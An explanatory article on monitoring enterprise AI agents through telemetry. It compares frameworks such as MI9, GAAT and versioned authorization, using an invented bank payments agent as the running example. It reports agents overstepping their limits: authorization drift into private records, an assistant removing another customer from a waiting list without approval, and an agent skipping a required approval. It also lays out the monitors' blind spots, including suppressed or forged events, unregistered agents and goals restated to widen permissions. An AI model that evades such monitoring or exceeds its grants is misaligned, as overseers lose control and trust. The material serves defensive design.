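# Telemetry-based security monitoring of AI agents in enterprises

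## What it means to oversee AI agents through telemetry

Telemetry-based monitoring of AI agents is a security practice in which an organisation records each step its agents take and runs automatic checks on those records while the agents are still working. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps, choosing each step itself and calling tools such as databases, mail or payment services. Telemetry is the stream of records that a running system emits about what it does, which other software collects for inspection. Security teams have gathered telemetry from servers and networks for decades. With agents, they also use it to decide, often within seconds, whether an agent may go ahead with its next step.

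Enterprises are likely to use AI agents for calendar management, security analysis and software deployment, among other tasks, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six national cyber agencies wrote together, highlights agents' ability to work towards objectives that aren't fully specified. A person supplies a goal, such as keeping a server's downtime low, and the agent works out the steps. Some agents also create sub-agents and hand them parts of the work.

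A hypothetical bank uses a payments agent to reconcile supplier invoices. The agent reads invoices from a mailbox, looks up the matching purchase order and delivery record, notes any discrepancy and, if the figures agree, starts a transfer through the bank's payments service. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report by authors from companies, universities and civil society, classes financial transactions as irreversible, along with deleted data and sent messages. If the bank doesn't discover a wrong transfer until the next morning, it may be unable to recover the money.

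### Why older controls fit badly

Banks already control who can handle payments. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) argue in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that enterprises built such controls for two kinds of user: employees, whom the organisation onboards, and software services, whose possible actions an engineer can list by reading the code. An AI agent, by contrast, may exist only for one task, and anyone who can call an API (the interface through which one program uses another) can create one. The model composes the agent's actions and their parameters at the moment of the call, so nobody can list them all in advance.

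Many problems start with access that an administrator grants once. Under role-based access control, the usual scheme, the payments agent receives a role at set-up and keeps the attached permissions until someone removes them. The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes how an attacker could exploit this. To reduce friction, an organisation gives a procurement agent overly broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. It evaluates the agent's permissions only at deployment, so the excess access remains. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments without setting off an alert.

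Gateway controls are also coarse. A gateway can allow or block access to the payments service, but as Oswal and Cadeddu point out, the bank cares about the payee and the amount, which are inside the request.

Even a control that reads the parameters usually evaluates each request alone. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, examines policy engines, which check whether a given user may perform a given action on a given resource. By design, they keep no memory of the session. An agent that has just read confidential files should perhaps not send a message outside the company, but the engine evaluates only the message, which is harmless in itself. Similarly, updating a supplier's bank details and paying that supplier are both routine for the payments agent, but doing both within a minute looks like invoice fraud.

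Logs could in principle reveal the pattern, but people tend to read them after the damage is done. The entries can also mislead. In the procurement scenario, the attacker works under the agent's trusted identity, so the entries look legitimate and delay detection. When an agent uses an employee's credentials, the logs record its actions as the employee's. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that an authorization decision is a control only if it comes before the action takes effect, and is otherwise a report.

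There are reasons to be cautious about this diagnosis. Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI and Tallam works for Kamiwaza, both vendors in this field, and neither paper measures how often the older controls fail when agents use them. The six agencies have nothing to sell and describe many of the same weaknesses, but they also argue from constructed scenarios.

### Events, traces and three kinds of check

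The basic unit of agent telemetry is the event, one recorded step such as a tool call, a change of goal or a message to another agent. A trace links the events of one task in order. For an invoice, the trace might show that the payments agent opened an email, looked up a purchase order, set a goal of settling the invoice, asked a manager for approval, received it and started a transfer. An enterprise can run three kinds of check on that trace, and each catches a failure that the other two could easily miss.

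Authorization is the decision whether an agent may take a given action on a given resource now. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) ties this decision to a specific request, including its material parameters, and to the authority in force at that moment. Suppose the payments agent cannot match an invoice because the supplier's record is out of date. Its goal shifts from reconciling the invoice to correcting the record, which it can edit because it still has write access to the supplier database from an earlier clean-up job. Comparing the request with the agent's current task would stop the edit, which a check made at set-up would allow.

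A sequence rule is a policy about the order or timing of several actions, such as requiring approval before payment. An agent might break this rule when it receives an invoice described as urgent in the covering email. It looks up the order, prepares the payment and starts the transfer without waiting for the manager's approval. The agent is allowed to make each of these calls, and the fault is the missing approval step.

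Behavioural drift is a measurable change in how an agent pursues the same goal compared with its own past behaviour. Suppose that over six weeks the payments agent opens the delivery record for fewer and fewer invoices before paying them. Its permissions are valid, and the manager approves each transfer, perhaps out of habit. No rule covers the delivery record because nobody anticipated that the agent would stop reading it. Only a comparison with the agent's earlier traces reveals the change.

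When a check fires, the agent must be contained. Containment is any restriction placed on a running agent, from closer monitoring to complete isolation.

### The arrangement in MI9

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, August 2025) combines these pieces in a single framework. The authors wrote it in the model risk management group at Barclays, which vets the models the bank relies on. Wang was an intern there and was also affiliated with Columbia University. The paper carries a notice that its views are the authors' own, and it presents MI9 as a design for institutions in general to adopt, not as a description of a system in use at Barclays.

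Developers build agents with various software kits, and each kit reports tool calls in its own format. When the payments agent makes a transfer, an adapter written for its kit translates the report into a common vocabulary. The transfer becomes a tool-call event labelled as a bank transfer and tagged with the agent's identity, its risk tier and the policies that apply. A central processor looks up the event in a Subscription Registry, which lists the monitoring modules that receive each kind of event, and passes it to every subscriber.

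Each module does its own work on the same event. The authorization module compares the transfer with the agent's current goal and history. The conformance engine, which is MI9's name for the component that checks sequence rules, moves forward any rule that mentions transfers. The drift detector adds the event to its statistics for that goal. An escalation controller collects the resulting signals, weights them by the agent's risk tier and selects one of four levels of containment:

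- closer monitoring, with human checkpoints for high-risk decisions
- a block on new plans and goals, while the current task finishes
- withdrawal of particular tools, or their replacement with read-only versions
- isolation in a controlled environment where tool calls return realistic but inert responses

A broken sequence rule is a violation, whereas drift counts only as a risk factor. The same violation brings a harsher response for an agent in a higher tier. Wang and colleagues prefer graded steps to a single off switch because halting an agent midway can itself do harm. Their example is a trading agent that stops and leaves positions unhedged. A payments agent that stops between the ledger entry and the transfer would leave the bank's books inconsistent.

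With a shared stream, a new check needs only a new subscription, and every module works from the same account of events. But if the adapter misses the transfer, all three modules miss it too. Wang and colleagues accept that the framework depends on thorough instrumentation and that agents behind opaque interfaces will leave blind spots. They also describe MI9 itself as a possible target for attackers and leave adversarial testing to future work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using several independent monitoring systems, which a single stream does not provide, to check agents' reports against system logs.

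*AGENTSAFE*, by Khan, Joyce and Habiba of IBM (2025), proposes nearly the same design as MI9: telemetry on the agent's goals and plans, a rules engine that also handles continuous authorization, drift detection, and graduated containment. It includes a plan for validating the design but no results. The joint guidance recommends authorization for each request, anomaly detection based on rules or behavioural baselines, and a comparison of active goals with approved ones. These sources agree on a fair amount of the design, but their agreement is weak evidence of how well it works.

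### A claim about scale

Wang and colleagues claim that MI9's authorization module provides "continuous security oversight that scales with agent autonomy" because it is integrated with the telemetry that also feeds the rules and the drift detector, so the claim in effect covers the whole arrangement.

In MI9, "scales" has a fairly definite meaning. An agent scores higher on an index if it acts more independently, adapts more or keeps more memory between sessions, and a higher score turns on more modules and more frequent monitoring. Monitoring effort therefore rises with autonomy by design. Whether oversight keeps up with the agents depends on three separate questions, which can have different answers.

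Automated checks may not be able to cope with the volume of telemetry. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that if a bank whose agents handle client onboarding logs every model call, reasoning step and tool call, storing and processing the records becomes impractically expensive. As a reason for optimism, they cite the AI developer Anthropic, which cut the computing overhead of its real-time classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier analysis only on the small share that looked risky. But those classifiers look for policy violations in a model's outputs, and the same approach may not work for long chains of actions.

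A check that uses little compute and runs on every event will still miss a harmful step that the events don't record or that no rule describes. MI9's high detection figures come from synthetic traces generated by a language model, so it remains unclear how well its checks would catch harmful steps in live systems.

Monitoring still leaves some decisions to people, who may not be able to keep up with them. Many of MI9's own examples end with a human decision, such as whether to authorize a blocked trade or how to respond to a drift alert. In the onboarding case, Srikumar and Nguyen note, the reviewer has to determine whether the agent made a defensible judgment or a discriminatory one, which takes knowledge of the business as well as skill at sorting alerts. Partnership on AI warns that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm operators or miss critical failures. If the payments agent handles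 ten times as many invoices and alerts rise in proportion, the bank can quickly rent more computers, but it will have a harder time finding experienced payments staff to review the alerts.

### Constraint as an alternative

Srikumar and Nguyen consider the objection that organisations should constrain agents by design instead of monitoring them. This would involve limiting what agents can do and sandboxing them, which means running them in a closed environment that they cannot reach out of. For example, a payments service could refuse the payments agent any payee outside an approved list, any amount above a fixed cap and any transfer without a manager's signature. Such limits apply before the money moves, work whether the agent has made a mistake or an attacker has taken it over, and produce no queue of alerts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly advise organisations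 to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

Srikumar and Nguyen reply that constraints depend on predicting failures, and that monitoring exists for the failures nobody predicted. This argument has some merit. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege (the minimum access a task requires) for an agent whose necessary actions may not be fully predictable at deployment, but they do not yet offer an answer. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report of an AI assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list while booking gym classes. Its user had not explicitly approved this step, and the assistant could not reverse it.

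However, the case for monitoring agents to catch unexpected failures rests heavily on drift detection, or on a person who reads the traces with some curiosity. An approved list can block failures that no one foresaw, because it blocks every action not listed as legitimate. It misses harm made out of legitimate actions, as when the payments agent pays a genuine invoice twice, to an approved supplier, under the cap, with two signatures from a busy manager. Monitoring needs foresight too, since someone has to write the authorization policy and think of the sequence rule. Of the three checks, drift detection is the one meant for failures that no one described in advance, and MI9 treats its signals as the least conclusive.

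Constraints also have a drawback, which Oswal and Cadeddu observe: when a control becomes a bottleneck, people run the agent outside it. Most designs therefore combine constraints with monitoring. Khan and colleagues put sandboxes and least privilege in place before telemetry begins, while MI9 applies a constraint late, by withdrawing tools. For the payments agent, reversibility suggests where to use each approach. Hard limits belong on the transfer, because the bank may never recover the money, while reconciliation can rely more on monitoring, because a clerk can still correct a wrong entry.

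## What agents record, and what the record leaves out

Suppose the payments agent receives an invoice for £18,400 from a furniture supplier, reconciles it and pays it. Wang and colleagues sort the events of such a task into three classes. Cognitive events are the agent's internal steps, such as setting a goal, starting a plan or reading from memory. Action events are operations on other systems, such as tool calls and requests for permission. Coordination events are exchanges with people or other agents. Here is an invented trace of the task in MI9's vocabulary.

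| Step | Event | Class | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | goal.set | cognitive | Reconcile invoice 4471 |
| 2 | plan.start | cognitive | Read the invoice, find the order, check delivery |
| 3 | tool.invoke | action | Open the email and its attachment |
| 4 | memory.read | cognitive | Retrieve a note that this supplier often splits deliveries |
| 5 | api.call | action | Fetch the purchase order |
| 6 | subagent.spawn | coordination | Create a sub-agent to check the delivery records |
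| 7 | agent.msg.send | coordination | The sub-agent reports two deliveries that add up to the full order |
| 8 | goal.set | cognitive | Settle invoice 4471 |
| 9 | auth.request | action | Request use of the payments service |
| 10 | human.escalate | coordination | Ask the manager for approval |
| 11 | approve.action | coordination | The manager approves |
| 12 | tool.invoke | action | Transfer £18,400 to the supplier |

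Each event carries the agent's identity, risk tier and policy context, so software can evaluate some events individually. MI9 gives the example of a rule that bars tier 2 agents from running shell commands without approval. The bank can also add its own event types, such as one recording that an invoice matched an order.

The three checks need different parts of this trace. A rule that approval must precede payment needs only steps 11 and 12. The authorization module also needs step 8, because a transfer makes sense for an agent settling an invoice but not for one still reconciling it. The drift detector needs the goals too. However, MI9's threat model assumes only that action events arrive. If the cognitive events are missing, the sequence rules mostly still work, but the other two checks lose the information that was supposed to make them better than older controls.

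Wang and colleagues claim that most violations by agents originate in cognitive behaviour, which ordinary monitoring misses. Their tests can't settle this because they use synthetic traces containing cognitive events that a real agent might not supply.

### OpenTelemetry's shared vocabulary

MI9's schema extends the semantic conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common formats and software for telemetry. These conventions are agreed names for the fields in a record, so that one vendor's software can interpret another's records. The project reached the highest maturity level of its host, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, in May 2026, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026).

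OpenTelemetry describes an agent's work mainly in spans, which are timed operations that can contain other spans. For the furniture invoice, one span would cover the agent's whole run and contain a span for each language model call and each tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* require the run's span to name the operation and the model provider. They also call for the agent's name, identifier and version where available, and recommend recording how much text, in tokens, went into and out of the model.

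OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets the rules for recording tool calls. A tool span, the record of one call, should include the tool's name and type, an identifier for the call and, if the call failed, the kind of error. The arguments passed to the tool and the result it returned are opt-in, so the software leaves them out unless someone turns them on. The model's instructions, the messages it receives and the text it produces are also opt-in.

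If the bank installs standard instrumentation and keeps the default settings, the record of step 12 shows when the agent called the transfer tool and that the call succeeded. It doesn't show the payee or the amount. The bank could use these records to check the order of the tool calls, but it could not discover that £18,400 had gone to the wrong account.

OpenTelemetry software normally exports a span after the operation has ended, because the duration and outcome aren't available until then. This suits engineers who are investigating a slow service, but it is too late to stop a bank transfer. A system that aims to block the payment has to produce its event before the call is sent, or hold the call until the checks have finished.

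The conventions are also unfinished. In May 2026 the database company Greptime (2026) described them as still in "Development" status, OpenTelemetry's label for conventions that may change. Datadog reported that the project moved them to their own repository in June. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the agent-software vendor TrueFoundry, Boyu Wang (2026) checked that repository on 21 August and found the same status and no official release.

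This means that field names can change after a monitoring team has written rules that use them. Version 1.37 of the conventions replaced the field that named the AI system with a new one for the model provider, and version 1.41 changed how software must name the span of a tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* says that instrumentation built on version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing the old names unless a user opts in to the new ones. Two agents in the same bank may therefore record the same fact under different names. A rule that looks for the new name finds nothing in the older agent's records and may well produce no error message.

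Some of this is improving. In May, OpenTelemetry's collector, the program that receives and forwards telemetry, gained a component that translates the field names of two rival schemes, OpenInference and OpenLLMetry, into the official ones. The conventions have also moved closer to MI9's cognitive events. Boyu Wang lists operations for planning and memory, but none for a change of goal.

### What GAAT adds to each event

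OpenTelemetry's agent and tool spans have no standard field for the country whose rules govern a piece of data, or for the agents that have already handled it. Pathak and Jain (2026), in *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, add such fields. Their system, GAAT, extends OpenTelemetry's records. Each event has a timestamp, a sending agent, a receiving agent, an operation and its context, along with five governance fields:

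- the classification of the data, for example as personal data
- the jurisdiction that applies to it
- its sensitivity
- its lineage, meaning the chain of agents it has passed through
- whether the system has verified the event, with "unknown" as a permitted answer

Pathak and Jain illustrate the use of lineage with an online shop run by several agents. An order agent sends a European customer's personal data to a shipping agent, which forwards it to an analytics agent in a US data centre. Checking each handover separately misses the breach, because the data is still in Europe at the first and the check on the second doesn't show that it came from a European customer. Only a record that follows the data through both handovers shows the breach. The payments agent could cause the same problem by passing a sole trader's invoice, which includes a home address, to a sub-agent that uses a service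 abroad.

Software fills in these fields, and it makes mistakes. Pathak and Jain collected 12,000 traces over 48 hours and counted about 37 violations that GAAT failed to prevent. In about 13 of these, the classifier had low confidence about whether the data was personal, and in about nine, a timeout or retry had cut the lineage short.

GAAT also signs every event with the agent's cryptographic key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key produced the event and that nobody has altered it since, but not that what the event records is true. If an attacker controls the software that writes the payments agent's events, they can use it to sign a false record of an approval. The scheme also fails if keys are stolen, as Pathak and Jain acknowledge.

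How the system handles an event it can't verify matters about as much as the signature. When Pathak and Jain sent forged events through GAAT, it detected 98.7% of them. Only 1.3% of the forgeries got past the controls when GAAT refused high-risk operations that lacked a verified record, compared with 18.4% when it let those operations continue. The stricter setting reduced the system's availability by 8.2% during the attack, because it also held up legitimate work. That reduction seems acceptable for a transfer that the bank may be unable to recover, but it's harder to justify for looking up a purchase order.

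### Detecting events that never arrive

A suppressed event leaves no signature to check, so GAAT learns the sequence of events each type of agent normally produces and looks for traces that don't fit.

Pathak and Jain first tried counting events and raising an alert when there were too few. This caught only 71% of omissions, because many agents legitimately work in bursts. They then turned to a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of a process whose stages an observer cannot see directly. The shop's order agent, for instance, has four phases: starting up, validating an order, routing it and confirming it. The monitoring system receives only events, and each phase tends to produce certain types of event.

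The model has two sets of probabilities. One, written a(i, j), is the chance that an agent in phase i moves next to phase j. The other, b(j, o), is the chance that phase j produces event o. For each new event, the model updates a running total for every phase:

α_t(j) = b(j, o_t) × Σ_i α_{t−1}(i) × a(i, j)

Here α_t(j) is the probability of seeing the first t events and ending in phase j. After the last event, the sum of these values over all phases is the likelihood of the whole sequence. If an event from the middle of an order is missing, the remaining events fit the model only through an improbable jump between phases, so the likelihood falls.

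Pathak and Jain trained the model on 8,000 normal traces (about 40,000 events) collected over 12 hours. They set the alert threshold at the 5th percentile of the likelihoods in the training data. With this method GAAT detected 92.3% of omissions.

The result is promising, but a bank would need to know how often this check raises false alerts before relying on it. The threshold is set at the 5th percentile, so about one in twenty of the normal training traces fell below it. If the bank's agents ran 10,000 ordinary tasks a day that resembled the training data, the check would raise about 500 false alerts. Pathak and Jain report a low false positive rate for GAAT as a whole, but no separate figure for this check.

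Pathak and Jain attribute the missed 7.7% to retries and fallbacks that were absent from the model's training data. This is puzzling, since unfamiliar behaviour should lower the likelihood and produce false alarms, not misses. Trace length may partly explain the misses. In the formula above, each further event either lowers the total likelihood or leaves it unchanged, so a trace that lacks its final event scores at least as high as the complete one. The final event in the payments trace is the transfer, and suppressing the record of it would not make the trace look more suspicious unless the model corrects for length or penalises a missing closing event, which Pathak and Jain don't discuss. A nightly comparison with the payments service's own ledger would reveal the gap, but only after the money had gone.

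Pathak and Jain also did not test how the check performs before an organisation has collected enough traces to train it, and their prototype used only agents built with the LangChain framework.

### Steps that no adapter captures

Even without an attacker, many events are missing from the record because the software never produced them. Frameworks differ in what they expose to MI9's adapters. According to the paper's integration table, the adapter for AutoGen captures messages between agents, the one for LlamaIndex captures document retrieval, and the one for OpenAI's agent kit captures tool calls, handovers and exchanges with the model. Only a framework that the organisation builds itself, with events added at each decision point, gets full coverage. For LangChain, the paper's main text describes comprehensive monitoring, but the table lists "limited cognitive events" and is probably more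 reliable.

Adapters also take work to build and maintain. A developer has to find where instrumentation can attach to the framework, map the framework's operations to the conventions and test the result (OpenTelemetry, 2026), then maintain the adapter as the framework changes. A bank with agents on four frameworks has to maintain four adapters.

Automatic instrumentation often misses tools written in-house because application code runs them directly. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to instrument these calls by hand. The bank's connection to its own payments service is likely to be custom code of this kind. It could be the agent's most dangerous tool and still be missing from the trace because a developer forgot to add a few lines of code.

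An agent that nobody registered produces no events. If an analyst in the finance department writes a script that connects a language model to the supplier database using her own credentials, the script has no adapter, no risk tier and no history for the drift detector to use. The omission check doesn't help either, because it looks for gaps in a sequence of events and the script produces none.

The bank could route all model traffic through a central gateway, which would capture some of these agents. Boyu Wang, whose employer sells such a gateway, describes it as a good place to record which model an application used, how long the call took and how many tokens it consumed, but says it does not capture planning, retrieval or tool calls inside the application, or any call that bypasses it. The database and the payments service receive the agent's requests whatever route its model traffic takes.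 If their logs contain changes that match no event in the agent telemetry, the bank has a reason to look for an unregistered agent, although changes made under the analyst's credentials may look like her own work.

### How far to trust recorded reasoning

Some cognitive events are more reliable than others. When the payments agent reads from memory in step 4, software can log the query to the memory store regardless of what the model writes about it. A goal event is as reliable as any other log entry if the bank's own code assigns the goal, but if the adapter extracts the goal from the model's text, the event records only the model's description of what it is doing.

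That description can be wrong. The model might write that it is settling a matched invoice when it never compared the figures, or when the covering email contained hidden instructions to treat the invoice as matched. The authorization module would then compare the transfer with the stated goal, find that they agree and allow it. In effect, the agent would have widened its own permissions by stating a different goal. MI9 partly protects against this by comparing declared changes of goal with the agent's behaviour and, by default, refusing changes that would move the agent into a higher risk tier. But changing the goal from reconciling an invoice to settling it need not move the agent up a tier, so the default refusal may not apply.

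Often the reasoning isn't available to record, and developers of tracing software were cautious about it in 2026. Boyu Wang writes that agent spans don't expose a model's private reasoning, and wouldn't even with perfect coverage under the conventions. Version 1.41 of the conventions added a count of the tokens a model uses for reasoning, so a trace can show that the payments agent reasoned at length before a transfer without including any of that reasoning.

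Recorded reasoning is still useful for investigating a wrong payment. If the agent suddenly mentioned an "urgent exception" just before the payment, that would be a good lead. But recorded reasoning is weak grounds for granting a permission. The bank would do better to release money based on evidence that other systems can confirm, such as the purchase order, the delivery record and the manager's approval.

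### Storage, sampling and personal data

Full traces are large, mainly because of the message content they store. Each time an agent calls a model, it usually sends the whole conversation so far, and the opt-in field for input messages records that history again. If an agent makes twelve calls and each adds one page, the spans together hold 78 pages (1 + 2 + … + 12) for a 12-page conversation. OpenTelemetry warns that such content may exceed the size limits of the systems that store telemetry.

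Processing the events seems fairly cheap by comparison. Pathak and Jain estimate that GAAT costs about $180 a month to run for five agents on Amazon's cloud and $720 for fifty. The fifty-agent setup used simulated agents that sent telemetry but made no model calls, and Pathak and Jain caution that their estimates may be too low.

The usual way to reduce volume is sampling, which means keeping only some of the traces. A system that samples at the start decides whether to keep a trace when a span opens. It may have the name of the operation, the model and the server's address by then, but not the outcome. It would keep or discard the trace of the furniture invoice task before anyone could know that the task would end in a transfer. A system that samples at the end holds unfinished traces in memory until they are complete, so it can keep every task that includes a payment or an error. According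 to Datadog, any change to the collector's configuration currently restarts all of its components, and the sampler loses the traces it was holding. OpenTelemetry has accepted a proposal to restart only the parts that changed.

Sampling affects the three checks unequally. Drift detection still works with a random tenth of the traces, which would show the payments agent opening fewer delivery records, though somewhat later. Authorization has to cover every transfer, so it needs the full record. Sequence rules fail when the system drops one of the steps they refer to, and patterns across tasks are even harder to detect. If the agent pays the same invoice in two separate tasks and the bank keeps a random 10% of traces, it will have records of both payments only 1% of the time.

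It therefore makes sense to run the checks on every event and sample only what goes into long-term storage. But if the bank keeps the traces that a check has flagged and discards most of the others, it loses most of the evidence about failures that no check was designed to find. Legal duties to keep logs may also limit what it can discard.

The content that makes traces expensive also makes them sensitive. OpenTelemetry's documentation warns that input and output messages are likely to contain personal data, and that tool arguments may contain sensitive information. For the payments agent, this includes suppliers' names, addresses and account numbers, and anything else people put in their emails. Engineers often have wide access to telemetry so that they can fix faults, but many of them would have no reason to read a supplier's bank details.

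OpenTelemetry offers three options for handling content. By default, the software records none. It can put the content in spans, which the documentation describes as best suited to settings such as testing before release. For production systems where volume or privacy is a concern, the documentation recommends storing the content elsewhere, with separate access controls, and keeping only a reference in the span. Boyu Wang advises organisations to write their policy before they turn on content capture, covering what they filter, where the data may go, how long they keep it and who can retrieve it.

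None of these options removes the conflict between privacy and oversight, because the payee and the amount are among the details the bank most needs to check. The bank can reduce the conflict by extracting a few fields for the monitoring system and leaving the rest of the invoice in restricted storage. The event could include the amount as it is and the account number as a keyed hash, a scrambled value that is always the same for the same account but can't feasibly be reversed without the key. A rule could then detect that the agent had paid an account the supplier had never used before, without showing the account number to everyone who can read the telemetry.

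## Authorization that is checked again as the agent works

When the payments agent moves from reconciling an invoice to correcting the supplier's record, role-based access control still allows the edit because the agent's identity and role have not changed. A role contains no information about the agent's goals.

Wang and colleagues describe a costlier case, in which a trading agent cleared for small retail trades moves on to institutional trades worth millions without exceeding its original permissions. The bank could define narrower roles, such as one for reconciling invoices and another for correcting records. But someone would have to list the agent's possible goals in advance, and something outside the agent would have to decide when it changes role.

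Employees often have more access than their current task requires, and banks tolerate this for reasons that don't apply to software. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* lists several, including professional judgement, supervision and the prospect of losing one's job. A clerk who still has write access to supplier records from an old project will probably leave them alone, or ask a colleague before changing them. The threat of losing a job doesn't deter an agent, so preventing unwanted actions depends more on what its permissions allow.

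### Older forms of continuous authorization

Researchers studied permissions that change during use well before companies deployed AI agents. Under usage control, a system can check a permission again while someone is still using the resource. For example, a contractor might lose access to a file mid-session because her contract has expired. Attribute-based access control decides access by rules about current facts, such as the requester's department, the size of the payment and the time of day, rather than by the requester's role. Zero trust drops the assumption that a request from inside the company network is safe, and bases each decision on the current state of the user and the device.

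*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* builds on all three ideas and acknowledges that reconsidering permissions as circumstances change is not new. Wang and colleagues claim more novelty for MI9, presenting three innovations on role-based access: permissions that depend on context, control over what sub-agents inherit, and revocation in the middle of a task. Attribute-based access already offered context-dependent permissions, and usage control already offered much of mid-task revocation. Later versions of usage control also covered delegation.

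More distinctively, MI9 includes the agent's goal among the facts a rule checks. The bank could allow edits to a supplier's record only while the agent is working on an open request to correct that record. An edit during a reconciliation would then fail, even with valid credentials. Such a rule is only as reliable as the system's information about the goal, which may come from the agent's own text.

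### How MI9 checks permissions during a task

MI9's authorization module, Continuous Authorization Monitoring (CAM), has three components. A context monitor uses telemetry to keep an up-to-date description of the agent, including its goal, past actions and risk level. A policy evaluation engine compares each authorization request with that description. A delegation graph records the permissions that agents pass to their sub-agents.

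Suppose the payments agent's goal is to reconcile the £18,400 furniture invoice. The bank's policy for that goal allows the agent to read the invoice mailbox, the purchase orders and the delivery records. The agent creates a sub-agent to check the deliveries and gives it read access to the delivery records for ten minutes. CAM links the two agents in the delegation graph and records the permission and its expiry time on the link.

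Once the figures match, the agent sets a new goal of settling the invoice. When an agent's goal changes significantly, CAM rechecks the permissions it already holds, without waiting for its next request. The bank's policy might now withdraw access to the mailbox, because the agent has finished reading, and let the agent request a transfer. If the agent had instead set a goal of changing the supplier's bank details, CAM could have withdrawn the agent's write access before the edit.

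Wang and colleagues add four guards to stop an agent from using this flexibility to widen its own access:

- An authority matrix lists who may delegate which permissions. The payments agent might be free to pass on read access to delivery records, but not access to the payments service.
- Each delegated permission has a recorded chain back to its source and an expiry time, so a sub-agent that outlives its task doesn't keep its access.
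- An approval has to come before the action that needs it.
- If a new goal would raise the agent's risk tier, CAM refuses the change by default.

The delegation chain also helps with investigations. If a sub-agent edits a supplier's record, the bank can check whether another agent explicitly gave it permission to do so, and who authorized that agent. If the bank finds that it granted a permission by mistake, it can use the graph to see which sub-agents inherited that permission. Wang and colleagues say the graph has formal security guarantees, but they don't specify them in their description of it.

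The fourth guard may not stop an agent from switching its goal to changing a supplier's bank details, because the tier reflects the agent's independence, adaptability and memory, not the stakes of a particular goal. The bank would need a separate rule for that goal. It would also have to decide which permissions suit every other goal, and an agent can describe its goals in countless ways. Much of the effort that used to go into assigning roles would go into classifying goals.

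CAM also needs events to arrive promptly. If the agent changes its goal and requests a transfer a fraction of a second later, the request may reach the engine before the context monitor has processed the change. The engine would then check the transfer against the old goal. Wang and colleagues assume that events arrive out of order only within certain bounds, and the bank would have to make sure its own systems stay within those bounds.

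### Approvals that go stale

A correct authorization decision can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* cites a case from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. A procurement agent obtains authorization for a purchase. Someone then lowers the user's spending limit, but the agent completes the purchase with its earlier authorization.

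The paper's approach, ACCA, handles such cases by numbering the versions of an agent's authority. In its main example, a trading agent gets authorization for an order under version 41, and the order waits in a queue. Before a worker program submits the order, new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. The order still carries version 41, so the gateway in front of the broker rejects it. The agent may be able to apply again, in which case the system makes a new decision under version 42.

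In symbols, let ε be the version under which the system approved a request, and N the version in force when the request reaches the gateway. The gateway rejects the request whenever

ε ≠ N

N rises by one each time the agent's effective authority changes, whether the agent gains authority or loses it.

In the trading example, the limit fell because new evidence came in, without anyone editing a policy. Existing evidence can also stop applying, so ACCA separates whether evidence is still valid from whether it applies to the current situation. Suppose the bank tested its payments agent on 2,000 sterling invoices from British suppliers and, given the results, let it pay up to £20,000 at a time. If invoices in other currencies start to arrive, the test results are still valid, but they are a poor guide to how the agent will handle the new invoices. The system could lower the limit until someone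 has tested the agent on those too.

A single version number stays the same if the manager withdraws her approval for one invoice, because the agent's general authority hasn't changed. The paper therefore proposes an optional second number, which changes when the facts behind individual approvals change. It also describes a digest, a short code that the system computes from the details of the approved request. The gateway computes the code again before it acts, so an approval for £18,400 can't be used to release £81,400.

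Versioning can delay legitimate work. The prototype uses one version number for all of an agent's permissions, so any change to them invalidates all of the agent's waiting requests. If the bank raises the agent's limit for one supplier, queued payments to every other supplier need authorization again. With hundreds of payments waiting at the end of the month, the delay could be noticeable.

The final check also has to happen shortly before the action takes effect. If the gateway compares the version numbers and then hands the transfer to an outside payment provider, the agent's authority could change before the provider acts. The bank needs the provider's help to prevent a transfer under outdated authority. For example, the provider could complete the transfer only if the version number is still current.

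The paper's tests run scripted scenarios in a trading prototype with a simulated broker. They check whether the gateway rejects outdated orders before they reach the broker, whether authority shrinks when evidence stops applying and later recovers, and whether irrelevant changes leave it unchanged. Such tests can show that the software follows its own rules in the cases its developer chose, but not how often approvals go stale in a working bank or how much legitimate work the gateway would delay. Because the broker is simulated, they also don't cover the gap between the final check and a real trade. The scheme also depends on each change being reported to the system. If the software that monitors market conditions fails to report a disruption, the version stays at 41 and the order goes through.

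### Overreach with valid credentials

An agent sometimes oversteps what its task permits because the extra access looks useful, even when no attacker is involved. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, call this authorization drift. In their opening example, an agent drafting a follow-up email already has a contact record with everything it needs, but it also queries private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox to enrich the draft. Similarly, the payments agent might respond to a puzzling invoice by searching the manager's mailbox for any mention of the supplier.

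Cao and colleagues define the boundary of a task as B = (D, T, S, H), where D is the data the agent may read, T is the tools it may use, S is the scope of the request and H is how long the agent may continue. A run counts as drift if any action falls outside one of these limits.

The Authorization Drift Benchmark has 648 tasks in seven fields, including finance, office work and security. The agent can complete each task through a compliant route that takes some effort, but there are also several tempting shortcuts. Details in the tools' results make an unauthorized next step look natural, without instructing the agent to take it. Software compares the agent's tool calls with a list of violations for that task. The evaluation covers 13 models and 25,207 runs.

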